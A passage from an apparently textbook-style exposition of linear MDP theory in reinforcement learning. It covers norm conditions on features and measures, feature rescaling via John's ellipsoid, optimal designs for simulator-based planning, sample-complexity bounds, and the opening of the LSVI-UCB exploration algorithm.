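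Suppose OLIVE observes the errors without noise. A candidate that survives has a vector ∫b_f dμ_{h−1} orthogonal to the feature vectors of all policies that previously exposed an error at step h. If this candidate later fails at step h, its policy must have a feature vector outside the span of the earlier ones. That can happen at most d times at each step, so there are at most dH failures. With noise, Jiang and colleagues prove a bound of about d²H³A log N/ε² episodes for N candidates, when the total reward of an episode is at most 1. The bound does not depend on the number of states. However, OLIVE takes a lot of computation because it has to go through the candidates one by one, and any list rich enough to be useful is enormous.

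### Linear transitions are also necessary

The lemma starts from linear transitions and concludes that backups are linear. Jin and colleagues prove a converse for the backups of individual policies. For a policy π, define

(T^π_h Q)(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + E[Q(s′, π(s′))]

Assume that the state space is finite and that every state has at least two actions with different feature vectors. If T^π_h Q is linear in φ for every linear Q and every policy π, then P_h must be linear in φ.

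For the proof, pick a state x and two of its actions, a and ā, with φ(x,a) ≠ φ(x,ā). Choose a weight vector w₀ such that w₀ᵀ(φ(x,a) − φ(x,ā)) = 1, which is possible because the difference is not zero, and let Q₀ = φᵀw₀. Take two policies π₁ and π₂ that agree everywhere except at x, where π₁ picks a and π₂ picks ā. Subtract one backup of Q₀ from the other. The rewards cancel, and so do the contributions of all next states except x:

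(T^{π₁}_h Q₀)(s,a′) − (T^{π₂}_h Q₀)(s,a′) = P_h(x|s,a′) · [Q₀(x,a) − Q₀(x,ā)] = P_h(x|s,a′)

Both backups are linear in φ by assumption, so their difference is too. Some vector μ_h(x) therefore satisfies P_h(x|s,a′) = ⟨φ(s,a′), μ_h(x)⟩ for all pairs (s,a′). Repeating this for every state x gives the d measures. The rewards are also linear, because the backup of Q = 0 is r_h.

In the example, suppose state 700 has actions with p = 0.3 and p = 0.8. Their feature vectors differ by (0.5, −0.5), so w₀ = (1, −1) gives Q₀ = 1 − 2p, which differs by 1 between the two actions. Switching the action at state 700 therefore changes the backup of a state-action pair with number p by p/500, the pair's probability of reaching state 700.

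The result fails without the condition on the actions. Suppose every state-action pair has the single feature 1 and the same reward. Then every linear Q is constant and so is its backup, even if the transitions have rank higher than 1. The proof also fails in a continuous state space, where any single state may have probability zero, so switching the action there changes nothing. Closure must hold for all policies. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (2020) gives a chain of states that is closed under the optimal backup with two features, but whose transitions do not have low rank.

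Linear action-value functions for every policy do not imply linear transitions and rewards either. Suppose a state has two actions, both with feature 1. The first gives reward 1, and no reward follows. The second gives reward ½ and leads to a state where every action has feature ½ and gives a final reward of ½. Both actions in the first state have value 1, so Q^π = φ for every policy. But they have different rewards and next states despite sharing a feature, so neither the rewards nor the transitions are linear in φ. Weisz and colleagues give an example of this kind and show that states where the choice of action doesn't affect the value are the only obstacle. If in every state the choice of action changes the value by at least some fixed α > 0 under some policy, then linear Q^π for all policies does imply linear transitions and rewards, with weights whose size grows like 1/α.

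## The norm bounds and what they keep under control

The formula P_h = ⟨φ, μ_h⟩ does not fix the size of anything in it. If we multiply every feature by 1,000 and divide the measures and reward weights by 1,000, the MDP stays the same. The learner's ridge regression does change, because it penalises large weights. A guarantee for the learner therefore needs a fixed scale, and Jin and colleagues add three conditions to the definition of a linear MDP:

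‖φ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair (s,a)

‖θ_h‖ ≤ √d for every step h

‖μ_h(𝒮)‖ ≤ √d for every step h

Here ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, and μ_h(𝒮) is again the vector of total masses.

### Why √d

The value √d comes from the tabular case, which, as Jamieson points out, lies exactly on the boundary. There d = SA, every φ(s,a) has length 1, and every measure is a probability distribution, so μ_h(𝒮) = (1, …, 1), which has length √d. The vector θ_h lists the SA rewards. Each reward is at most 1, so θ_h has length at most √d, with equality if every reward is 1.

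The 1,000-state example also satisfies the bounds. Its features (1−p, p) have length at most 1, its total masses (1, 1) have length √2, and θ = (0, 1) has length 1. The alternative features (1, p) are too long, reaching length √2 at p = 1. Dividing them by √2 and multiplying the measures and θ by √2 fixes this. The total masses become (√2, 0) and θ becomes (0, √2), both of length √2.

The bounds also prevent the features from being too short. Since φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(𝒮) = 1, we have ‖φ(s,a)‖ ‖μ_h(𝒮)‖ ≥ 1, and because ‖μ_h(𝒮)‖ ≤ √d, it follows that ‖φ(s,a)‖ ≥ 1/√d. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Linear MDPs via Online Experiment Design* proves the same lower bound for the average feature vector E_π[φ_h] of any policy. In the example, a pair with p = ½ has the feature vector (½, ½), whose length is 1/√2, the smallest the bound allows when d = 2.

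### The size of the value weights

The weights of a policy's action-value function are w^π_h = θ_h + ∫V^π_{h+1} dμ_h. The value V^π_{h+1} lies between 0 and H. Suppose that integrating a function against μ_h gives a vector at most √d times as long as the function's largest absolute value. Then

‖w^π_h‖ ≤ ‖θ_h‖ + ‖∫V^π_{h+1} dμ_h‖ ≤ √d + H√d ≤ 2H√d

Jin and colleagues use this bound throughout their analysis. Since only H − h steps remain after step h, the same argument gives the slightly tighter bound (H − h + 1)√d. A tabular MDP in which every reward is 1 reaches this tighter bound, because its weights are the action values, which all equal H − h + 1. In the 1,000-state example, the optimal weights at step H − 1 were (0.6, 1.9). Their length is 1.99, which is below the bound of 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

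### Total mass and total variation

The assumption in that derivation holds if the measures are non-negative. In that case |∫V dμ_h^(i)| is at most max|V| times the total mass of μ_h^(i), so the length of ∫V dμ_h is at most max|V|·‖μ_h(𝒮)‖. This bound can fail for signed measures, because a large positive part and a large negative part can cancel in the total mass but not in the integral of a function V that is large on one part and small on the other. The bound then has to use each measure's total variation, which is its positive mass plus the size of its negative mass.

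We can see this by rewriting the 1,000-state example with a small number δ > 0:

φ″ = (1/√2, δ(1−2p)/√2)

μ″ = ((μ₁+μ₂)/√2, (μ₁−μ₂)/(δ√2))

The δ cancels in the inner product, which is (μ₁+μ₂)/2 + (1−2p)(μ₁−μ₂)/2 = (1−p)μ₁ + pμ₂, as before. For δ ≤ 1 the features have length at most 1. The total masses are (√2, 0), because μ₁ and μ₂ both have mass 1, so ‖μ″(𝒮)‖ = √2 = √d. Now let V be H on states 1 to 500 and 0 on the others. Then

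∫V dμ″ = (H/√2, H/(δ√2))

At δ = 0.01 the second weight is about 71H, although the bound H√d would allow only 1.41H. The weight grows without limit as δ approaches 0.

One might hope that the bound on θ_h rules such cases out. It does exclude the example's own reward p, which would need the weights (1/√2, −1/(δ√2)) in these features. It doesn't help if the reward has a feature of its own. Take H = 2 and a reward ρ that is 1 in states 1 to 500 and 0 elsewhere, with

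φ = (1, δ(1−2p), ρ)/√3, μ = √3·((μ₁+μ₂)/2, (μ₁−μ₂)/(2δ), 0), θ = (0, 0, √3)

This MDP meets all three conditions with d = 3. At step 2 the value is 1 in the lower half and 0 in the upper half, so the second weight at step 1 is √3/(2δ). At δ = 0.01 this is about 87, which exceeds the bound 2H√d ≈ 6.9. The lemma of Jin and colleagues therefore does not follow from their conditions as worded, which allow signed measures but limit only their total masses.

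A stronger condition closes the gap. Krishnamurthy requires that

‖∫f dμ_h‖ ≤ √d for every function f with |f| ≤ 1

and it follows at once that any function with values in [0, H] has weights of length at most H√d. Choosing f = 1 everywhere gives back the bound on the total masses. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) uses the same condition with a constant in front of √d, and also lets the features have length up to a constant times √d.

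Other papers use still stronger conditions. Some replace each measure's total mass with its total variation and bound the length of the resulting vector. *Instance-Dependent Near-Optimal Policy Identification* does this, and *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026) calls this version standard. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2023) states its weight bound in the same terms. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) instead takes the length of the vector of masses at each next state and requires these lengths to sum to at most √d.

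The table gives all four quantities for the 1,000-state example. The limit is √2 ≈ 1.41 in each row.

| Quantity | Features (1−p, p) | φ″ with δ = 0.01 | φ″ with δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the vector of total masses | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Largest ‖∫f dμ‖ over \|f\| ≤ 1 | 1.41 | 141 | 1.41 |
| Length of the vector of total variations | 1.41 | 141 | 2 |
| Sum over next states of ‖μ(s′)‖ | 2 | 141 | 2 |

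The third quantity depends on the choice of axes, since the features in the last column are those in the first turned by 45 degrees. The fourth, the sum of ‖μ(s′)‖ over all states s′, is too large in every column, and no other choice of features would help. If ‖φ‖ ≤ 1, then ‖μ(s′)‖ is at least P(s′|s,a) for every pair. When the example has pairs with p = 0 and p = 1, each of the thousand states is reached from some pair with probability 1/500, so the sum is at least 2. Limiting it to √d therefore excludes a simple linear MDP. *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the sum as a constant of the MDP, which then appears in its bound on the weights.

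The weaker, total-mass wording is still common. It appears in Jamieson, in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, and in Hong, Chae and colleagues' (2024) paper on maximising the long-run average reward in linear MDPs. It is harmless when the measures are non-negative. In a lower-bound construction, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) checks only that the total masses have length √d. Its measures are all zero except one, which is √d times the uniform distribution, so the stronger condition holds too. *Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* and *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) avoid the issue by assuming that the measures are probability distributions, which gives the narrower model described earlier.

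### Rescaling the features

Krishnamurthy's condition costs nothing, because a suitable change of coordinates makes it true in any linear MDP with bounded features. Jin and colleagues wrote that their conditions involve no loss of generality, but they gave no proof. The proof comes from Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*. They show that if the feature vectors span all d dimensions, there is an invertible matrix A such that ‖Aφ(s,a)‖ ≤ 1 for every pair, and such that for any vector z

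‖A⁻¹z‖ ≤ √d·F, where F is the largest value of |φ(s,a)ᵀz| over all pairs

The new features are φ′ = Aφ and the new weights are z′ = A⁻¹z, so φ′ᵀz′ = φᵀz and every function keeps the same values. If a function's absolute value never exceeds F, its new weight vector has norm at most √d·F.

The matrix A comes from the ellipsoid of smallest volume that contains all the feature vectors and their negatives. Including the negatives makes the set symmetric, so the ellipsoid is centred at zero and consists of the vectors u with uᵀBu ≤ 1 for some positive definite matrix B. A is the square root of B. Multiplying by A turns the ellipsoid into the unit ball, so every new feature has length at most 1.

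The bound on z′ comes from a theorem by the mathematician Fritz John. If the smallest ellipsoid around a symmetric set is the unit ball, then the set touches the sphere at points u_1, …, u_m for which some non-negative numbers c_1, …, c_m satisfy

Σ_i c_i u_i u_iᵀ = I

The contact points are spread over all directions. If they left some direction poorly covered, we could squeeze the ball in that direction, widen it slightly in the others, and get a smaller ellipsoid that still contained the set.

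Each matrix u_i u_iᵀ has trace 1, and the identity has trace d, so the c_i add up to d. Each u_i is a new feature vector or its negative (or a limit of such vectors, if there are infinitely many), so |u_iᵀz′| ≤ F. Therefore

‖z′‖² = z′ᵀ(Σ_i c_i u_i u_iᵀ)z′ = Σ_i c_i (u_iᵀz′)² ≤ dF²

which is the claim. The numbers c_i/d are also the sampling proportions of a G-optimal design, a tool for choosing where to collect data with a simulator.

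Wei and colleagues apply the result to z = θ_h, where F ≤ 1 because rewards are at most 1, and to z = μ_h(𝒮), where φᵀz is always 1. But A depends only on the features, so the same A works for every z, including z = ∫f dμ_h for any f with values between −1 and 1. For this z, φ(s,a)ᵀz is the expected value of f at the next state, which also lies between −1 and 1. This gives ‖∫f dμ′_h‖ ≤ √d for all such f and every step h, and the bound on the value weights follows as before.

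In the δ example with p running from 0 to 1, the feature vectors and their negatives lie on two sides of a rectangle with corners (±1, ±δ)/√2. The smallest ellipse containing this rectangle has half-axes 1 and δ, so A multiplies the second coordinate by 1/δ. The new features are (1, 1−2p)/√2, which is the case δ = 1 in the table. The weights change from (H/√2, H/(δ√2)) to (H/√2, H/√2), which has length H. The two contact points (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with c₁ = c₂ = 1, are enough for John's theorem here.

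In general, no choice of coordinates gives a bound smaller than √d. Suppose there are d states with one action each, and each state leads to a different state. Then each next state i has a vector of masses m_i whose inner product with some feature vector is 1. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so ‖m_i‖ ≥ 1. If independent fair coin flips set each f(i) to +1 or −1, the average squared length of Σ_i f(i)m_i is Σ_i ‖m_i‖² ≥ d, so some f gives a vector of length at least √d.

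To rescale the features, the learner must know every feature vector in advance, including those of states it has never visited. It does not need data or knowledge of the transitions or rewards, but finding the ellipsoid may take a lot of computation when there are many state-action pairs. If the features do not span d dimensions, the learner first drops the redundant ones. The learner can also keep the original features and get the same effect by replacing the penalty λ‖w‖² with λwᵀB⁻¹w.

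The rescaling does not guarantee the stronger conditions. It limits the total variation of each measure to √d, so the vector of total variations can have Euclidean norm as large as d. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) accordingly cites Wei and colleagues only for the bounds on φ and θ. It lists the bound on total variations as a separate technical assumption, with a constant D in front of √d.

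### Where the bounds enter a learning proof

**The bias of ridge regression.** Suppose the labels are y_i = φ_iᵀw plus noise with mean zero. The error of the ridge estimate is

ŵ − w = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i·noise_i − λΛ⁻¹w

The last term is there even without noise, because the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because Λ is at least λI, its effect on the prediction at φ is at most

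√λ·‖w‖·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)

The elliptical norm of φ, √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), is larger when the data contain less information about the direction φ. The learner's exploration bonus is β times this norm, so β has to cover the bias √λ‖w‖ as well as the noise. Jin and colleagues set λ = 1 and β to about dH, which is large enough because the bias is at most 2H√d.

The labels contain the learner's own estimate V̂_{h+1}, so the w in this formula is θ_h + ∫V̂_{h+1} dμ_h. Since V̂_{h+1} need not be the value function of any policy, the proof needs the condition on ∫f dμ_h for general f, not just a bound on the policy weights w^π_h. If the weights are only known to have norm at most W, the learner can choose λ = dH²/W² so that √λ·W is still H√d. The rest of the analysis depends on λ only through logarithms.

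**The number of possible value functions.** The regression has to be accurate for every V̂ the learner might produce. The covering argument that shows this counts how many functions it takes to approximate all of them to within a small error η. Jin and colleagues show that the logarithm of this number is at most

d·log(1 + 4L/η) + d²·log(1 + 8√d·β²/(λη²))

where L is the largest possible length of ŵ. The condition ‖φ‖ ≤ 1 is what makes nearby weights give nearby functions, since |φᵀ(w − w′)| ≤ ‖w − w′‖.

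The bound on L comes from the ridge objective and does not use the measures. The objective is no larger at the estimate ŵ than at the zero vector, so λ‖ŵ‖² is at most the sum of the squared labels. With n labels of size at most 2H, this gives ‖ŵ‖ ≤ 2H√(n/λ). Jin and colleagues prove a bound that is larger by a factor of √d, and *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* proves the version without √d for labels of size at most H. The extra factor hardly matters, because L appears inside a logarithm. Making L a thousand times larger would add only about 7d to the total.

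**The sum of the elliptical norms.** The regret depends on the sum of the bonuses over all episodes. Let φ_k be the feature vector the learner meets at a given step h in episode k, and let Λ_k be the matrix built from the earlier episodes. If ‖φ_k‖ ≤ 1 and λ ≥ 1, the elliptical potential argument gives

Σ_k φ_kᵀΛ_k⁻¹φ_k ≤ 2d·log(1 + K/λ)

The bound on feature length keeps each term of the sum at or below 1, as the proof requires, and limits how fast Λ_k can grow. With d = 2, λ = 1 and a million episodes, the sum is at most about 55. If features could have length up to R, λ would have to be at least R², and the logarithm in the bound on the sum would contain R²K/λ.

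## Planning with a simulator

With a simulator, the learner can sample any state-action pair without first reaching that state, so it only has to decide which pairs to sample and how often. In a linear MDP, a small set of pairs is enough, because each Bellman backup has only d unknown coefficients.

With a simulator, a planner can find a good action at a given state without features, using a number of samples that doesn't depend on the number of states. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) describes an older method that does this by sampling a tree of possible futures from that state. The size of the tree grows exponentially with H. With two actions, ten sampled next states per action and 20 steps, it has about 10^26 leaves. Linear transitions reduce this exponential growth to a polynomial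 in d and H.

### Least-squares value iteration

Least-squares value iteration is ordinary value iteration with each exact backup replaced by a regression. The learner first fixes a list of pairs (s_i, a_i) and a number of simulator calls n_i for each, n calls in total. It then works backwards from h = H:

1. Call the simulator n_i times at each pair (s_i, a_i) for step h.
2. Label each transition with its reward plus V̂_{h+1}(s′), where V̂_{H+1} = 0.
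3. Fit weights ŵ_h to the labels by least squares on φ.
4. Set V̂_h(s) = max_a φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h, cut off at 0 and H, and move to step h−1.

The resulting policy takes the action with the largest φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h. The learner computes V̂_{h+1} only at the next states it draws, so it never stores a value for every state.

In the 1,000-state example, suppose the list consists of one pair with p = 0 and one with p = 1, and the learner makes 10,000 calls at each. At step H the labels are the rewards, 0 and 1, so ŵ_H = (0, 1). At step H−1 the average value of the next states is close to 0.6 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second, each with a standard error of at most 0.005. Adding the rewards gives weights close to (0.6, 1.9), the exact answer found earlier. The learner makes 20,000 calls per step, and would make the same number with a billion states.

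The fitted weights ŵ_h differ from the correct weights only by zero-mean noise, because the exact backup of V̂_{h+1} is linear in φ and the learner draws fresh transitions at each step, independent of V̂_{h+1}.

### Choosing the pairs

Suppose the learner had instead sampled pairs with p = 0.4 and p = 0.6. These also determine a straight line, but the prediction at p = 0 is three times the average at 0.4 minus twice the average at 0.6. Its variance is 3² + 2² = 13 times that of a single average, so the learner needs 13 times as much data for the same accuracy at p = 0. With pairs at 0.49 and 0.51, it needs about 1,250 times as much. With pairs at 0 and 1, every prediction is a weighted average of the two measured values and is no noisier than they are.

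To compare choices in general, let ρ be the share of the calls that goes to each pair, and let

G(ρ) = Σ ρ(s,a) φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ

With n calls, the variance of the prediction at φ is at most φᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ/n times the largest variance of a label. A G-optimal design is a ρ that minimizes the largest value of φᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ over all pairs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is d. In the example with d = 2, splitting the calls equally between p = 0 and p = 1 gives φᵀG(ρ)⁻¹φ = 2((1−p)² + p²), which is at most 2. Splitting them equally between p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 gives 26 at p = 0.

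No design can make the maximum of φᵀG⁻¹φ smaller than d, because its average over the design is the trace of G⁻¹G, which is d. The contact points u_i from the rescaling argument, with shares c_i/d, give a design that reaches d. Since Σc_i u_i u_iᵀ = I, G equals I/d in the rescaled coordinates, so φᵀG⁻¹φ = d‖φ‖² ≤ d, and this value is the same in the original coordinates. At most d(d+1)/2 contact points are needed, because a symmetric d-by-d matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries.

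The design also limits how far errors in the measurements can spread. If every averaged label is wrong by at most β, the prediction at any pair is wrong by at most β√d, because

Σ ρ(a)|φᵀG⁻¹φ_a| ≤ √(Σ ρ(a)(φᵀG⁻¹φ_a)²) = √(φᵀG⁻¹φ) ≤ √d

where a runs over the pairs in the design. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use this argument with a smaller list. If one accepts 2d in place of d, then 4d log log d + 16 pairs are enough. For d = 100 that is about 630 pairs, where the exact design may need 5,050.

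### How the errors add up

Jamieson turns these facts into a sample count. Each label differs from its mean by at most H. In any single direction, the error Λ^{1/2}(ŵ_h − w_h) is a weighted sum of independent noise terms and is of order H. Controlling all directions at once takes a grid of 6^d directions, and this adds d log 6 to the logarithm in the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖Λ^{1/2}(ŵ_h − w_h)‖ ≤ 2H√(2(d log 6 + log(2/δ)))

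which is of order H√d. The design guarantees an elliptical norm of at most √(d/n) at every pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error ζ_h of the fitted backup is then at most of order

√(d/n) · H√d = Hd/√n

By the bound in the first section, the policy's shortfall is at most 2(ζ_1 + … + ζ_H), which is of order H²d/√n. To bring this down to ε, the learner needs n, the number of calls per step, to be of order d²H⁴/ε², for a total of order d²H⁵/ε². Rounding each n_i up to a whole number adds fewer than d² calls per step. *Provably Efficient Reward-Agnostic Navigation with Linear Value Iteration* (2020) gives the same order.

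The robot arm's state consists of seven angles and seven speeds. A constant, these 14 numbers, their squares and their pairwise products make 120 features. With H = 20 and ε = 1, planning takes about 5 × 10^10 simulator calls, leaving out constants and logarithms. The simulator that would need 300 billion years to visit every state of the coarse grid would make these calls in under a minute. This holds only if the arm's transitions are linear in the 120 features, which is a much stronger assumption than the choice of features itself.

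The errors add up over the steps rather than multiplying because the backup of V̂_{h+1} is exactly linear. When only Q\* is linear, planning can take exponentially many calls. Each step of least-squares value iteration can then amplify the previous step's error by a factor of about √d, and Weisz and colleagues prove a bound of H⁵d^{H+1}/ε² for the algorithm.

One of the two factors of d comes from requiring accuracy in every direction. With finitely many states and actions, it is enough to control the error at SA feature vectors, so log(SA) replaces that d and the total becomes dH⁵log(SA)/ε². In the tabular case, where d = SA, this is one factor of H above the best possible order.

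### Anchor pairs and parametric Q-learning

In the discounted problems that Yang and Wang study, there is no last step, the transitions never change, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, for a fixed γ < 1. The total is at most 1/(1−γ), which plays the part of H. At γ = 0.99 it is 100. They assume a known reward function, so the learner has to estimate only the expected value of the next state:

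Q_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + γφ(s,a)ᵀw

Their basic method, phased parametric Q-learning, uses d state-action pairs whose feature vectors are linearly independent. In each of roughly 1/(1−γ) rounds, the learner draws next states at these pairs, averages the current value estimate over them, and solves d equations for the d entries of the new w. Every other feature vector is a linear combination of the d chosen ones. Let L be the largest sum of the absolute weights in these combinations. The pairs at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6 have L = 3 + 2 = 5, and those at p = 0 and p = 1 have L = 1. Choosing the d pairs whose feature matrix has the largest determinant in absolute value gives L ≤ d, because by Cramer's rule no weight can then exceed 1 in absolute value.

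The basic method needs about

dL²/((1−γ)⁷ε²)

simulator calls. The seventh power is easy to account for. The labels are of size 1/(1−γ), their errors add up over 1/(1−γ) steps, and acting greedily on slightly wrong values at every future step costs another 1/(1−γ). Squaring the product gives the sixth power, and drawing fresh samples in each round gives the seventh.

Their second method requires the anchor pairs described earlier. With d anchors, it finds a policy that is within ε of the best from every starting state using

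d/((1−γ)³ε²)

calls, up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99 the two bounds differ by a factor of 10^8.

Part of the saving comes from deliberately underestimating values. The learner subtracts an error margin from each anchor's average, so that with high probability the estimate there is below the true value. The estimates at all other pairs are then also too low, because the weights on the anchors are never negative. With a negative weight, lowering the estimate at an anchor would raise it somewhere else. The policy is then at least as good as its estimated value, which removes the loss from acting on wrong values.

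The learner also estimates the expected next value accurately for one reference function. In later rounds, it estimates only the small difference between the current function and the reference, which takes far fewer samples than a new full estimate.

The last saving comes from a tighter bound on the noise. Write H for 1/(1−γ), and let σ_t be the standard deviation of the optimal value of the next state at step t. The basic analysis bounds each σ_t by H, which bounds their sum by H². But the σ_t² add up to the variance of the total reward, which is at most of order H². The sum of the σ_t is therefore at most of order √(H · H²) = H^{3/2}. With m samples per anchor the final error is of order H^{3/2}/√m, so m = H³/ε² is enough.

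Yang and Wang also prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If an algorithm makes fewer than some constant times d/((1−γ)³ε² log(1/ε)) calls, there is an MDP with d features on which it misses the target with probability at least 1/3. Their proof sorts the state-action pairs into d groups whose members behave identically. The problem is then as hard as a tabular MDP with d state-action pairs, for which the lower bound was already known. The bound still applies when anchors exist.

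Some kinds of features have anchors by construction. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) gives storage control as an example. If the features interpolate between battery levels 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, those levels are the anchors, and a charge of 30 has weight 0.8 on level 25 and 0.2 on level 50. These anchors are convenient, but they do not make the transitions linear. In a linear MDP, the next-state distribution for a battery left at 30 would have to be a mixture of the distributions for 25 and 50, with the same weights.

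### The best possible order without anchors

The anchors are the corners of the set of feature vectors, and there can be far more than d of them. If the features consist of a constant and 20 other coordinates that range independently between −1 and 1, then d = 21, but the number of anchors in the guarantee is 2^20, more than a million.

Without a limit on the number of anchors, the number of simulator calls needed grows with d² rather than d. Weisz, György and colleagues (2022) prove in *Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* that any planner needs at least a constant times d²/((1−γ)³ε²) calls in the worst case, even when the MDP is exactly linear. The result requires d ≥ 3, γ ≥ 7/12, a small enough ε and a failure probability of at most 0.08.

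*Regularization and Variance-Weighted Regression Achieves Minimax Optimality in Linear MDPs* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2023) matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier result, from *Best Policy Identification in Linear MDPs* (2022), had a fourth power of 1/(1−γ). Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm estimates the variance of the next state's optimal value, divides each squared error in the regression by it, and chooses the design for the rescaled features. The prediction error at a state-action pair then scales with σ(s,a) instead of the largest possible value, so the argument about the sum of the σ_t applies without anchors. The algorithm also acts on a running average of its past estimates, so noise from different rounds partly cancels. Kitamura and colleagues show that unweighted least squares can fall short of the optimal order. Their neural-network version improved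 standard methods on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

| Method or limit | Condition | Simulator calls, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares value iteration | episodes of H steps | d²H⁵/ε² |
| Basic parametric Q-learning | d pairs with weights summing to at most L | dL²/((1−γ)⁷ε²) |
| Parametric Q-learning with anchors | d anchors | d/((1−γ)³ε²) |
| Variance-weighted value iteration | none on anchors | d²/((1−γ)³ε²) |
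| Lower bound | d anchors | d/((1−γ)³ε²) |
| Lower bound | none on anchors | d²/((1−γ)³ε²) |

The bound d²/((1−γ)³ε²) is the best known as of the end of 2026, and only its logarithmic factors can be improved. The first row is not directly comparable because its transitions may change from step to step. The same variance argument would save one factor of H in that setting.

In the tabular case, *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) proves that the corresponding number of samples is of order SAH³/ε² for one known reward function. For m reward functions, the number grows by a factor of min{S, log(em)}. Linear features therefore reduce the number of samples needed when d² is well below SA.

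The policy of Kitamura and colleagues changes over time, although a discounted problem always has an optimal policy that does not. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, obtain a fixed policy using d²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) simulator calls. The same number is enough when the policy must also keep the total of a second reward, such as a measure of safety, no more than ε below a required level. Their algorithm adds a multiple of the second reward to the first, solves the resulting unconstrained MDP, adjusts the multiple and repeats, using the same simulated data every time. If the total may not fall below the required level at all, the number of calls rises to d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²b²), where b is the largest margin by which any policy can exceed that level.

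*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* requires that two runs on different samples return exactly the same policy with high probability. The algorithm rounds the fitted weights to a randomly shifted grid that both runs share. With a list of k state-action pairs, the guarantee requires d⁶k³H²³/ε⁸ simulator calls, far more than an ordinary planner needs. In experiments on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, a fraction of a standard dataset was enough.

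### What planning costs in computation

These bounds count simulator calls, not computing time, which can depend on the number of states and actions. According to Lattimore and colleagues, finding a near-optimal design takes about SAd² operations, because the algorithm has to examine every feature vector. This is infeasible for the robot arm's 10^28 grid states. If the set of feature vectors has a simple known shape, such as the segment in the 1,000-state example, one can write the design down without a search.

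Once the learner has a design, the regression takes little compute. The matrix Λ is the same at every step, so the learner inverts it once, in about d³ operations. Most of the remaining computation is maximising over actions, because the label of every sampled transition contains max_a φ(s′,a)ᵀŵ_{h+1}. With A actions, this takes about Ad multiplications per label and d³AH⁵/ε² in total. For the robot arm with 100 possible actions, that is about 5 × 10^14 multiplications, or nine minutes at 10^12 per second.

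The number of actions can be very large. Ten settings for each of seven motors make ten million actions, which increases the nine minutes to about 20 months. If φ is linear in the motor settings, the best setting of each motor can be found separately. Otherwise, as Yang and Wang point out, every maximisation over continuous actions is a nonlinear optimisation problem. Choosing each action with the finished policy requires solving the same problem, although the policy stores only dH numbers.

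Some simulators can't start from an arbitrary state. A video game emulator, for example, can reload a saved position but can't easily construct a new one. Weisz and colleagues published a planner in 2022 that works under this restriction, called local access. It needs features only for the states it has already visited, and it adds to its list of informative state-action pairs as it runs, so it never searches the whole state space for a design. Its computing time grows with d⁴A and does not depend on S. But it guarantees a good policy only from the given starting state, and it needs about d²/((1−γ)⁶ε²) simulator calls for a shortfall of ε, which is above the best possible order.

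## Learning by exploration: least-squares value iteration with a bonus

Without a simulator, the learner sees only the states that its own actions lead to, so it can't follow a design that lists which pairs to sample. Random actions don't solve the problem either. If a reward lies behind 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, a learner that picks at random finds it about once in a million episodes. In 2019 Jin and colleagues solved the problem by adding one term to least-squares value iteration. In their algorithm, LSVI-UCB, the estimated value of each action includes an exploration bonus, and the learner always takes the action with the highest total. (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound".)

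LSVI-UCB was the first algorithm for linear MDPs to need only polynomial data and computing time without a simulator or further assumptions. OLIVE, described earlier, needs a polynomial number of episodes but an enormous amount of computation. Yang and Wang independently published an exploration algorithm in the same year, but for a narrower model in which a small unknown matrix determines all the transitions.

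### The algorithm line by line

At the start of episode k the learner has a record of k−1 episodes. Write φ_i for the feature vector it met at step h of episode i, r_i for the reward there and s′_i for the state that followed. The learner sets V̂_{H+1} = 0 and works backwards from h = H to h = 1:

1. Λ_h = λI + Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ
2. ŵ_h = Λ_h⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i [r_i + V̂_{h+1}(s′_i)]
3. Q̂_h(s,a) = min{φ(s,a)ᵀŵ_h + β√(φ(s,a)ᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ(s,a)), H}
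4. V̂_h(s) = max_a Q̂_h(s,a)

It then plays the episode. At each step it takes the action with the largest Q̂_h(s,a) in the current state and records the reward and the next state.

The matrix Λ_h records which directions of feature space the data cover at step h. The weights ŵ_h come from the same ridge regression as before. The learner recomputes every label in each episode because V̂_{h+1} changes between episodes. The bonus is β times the elliptical norm of φ(s,a).

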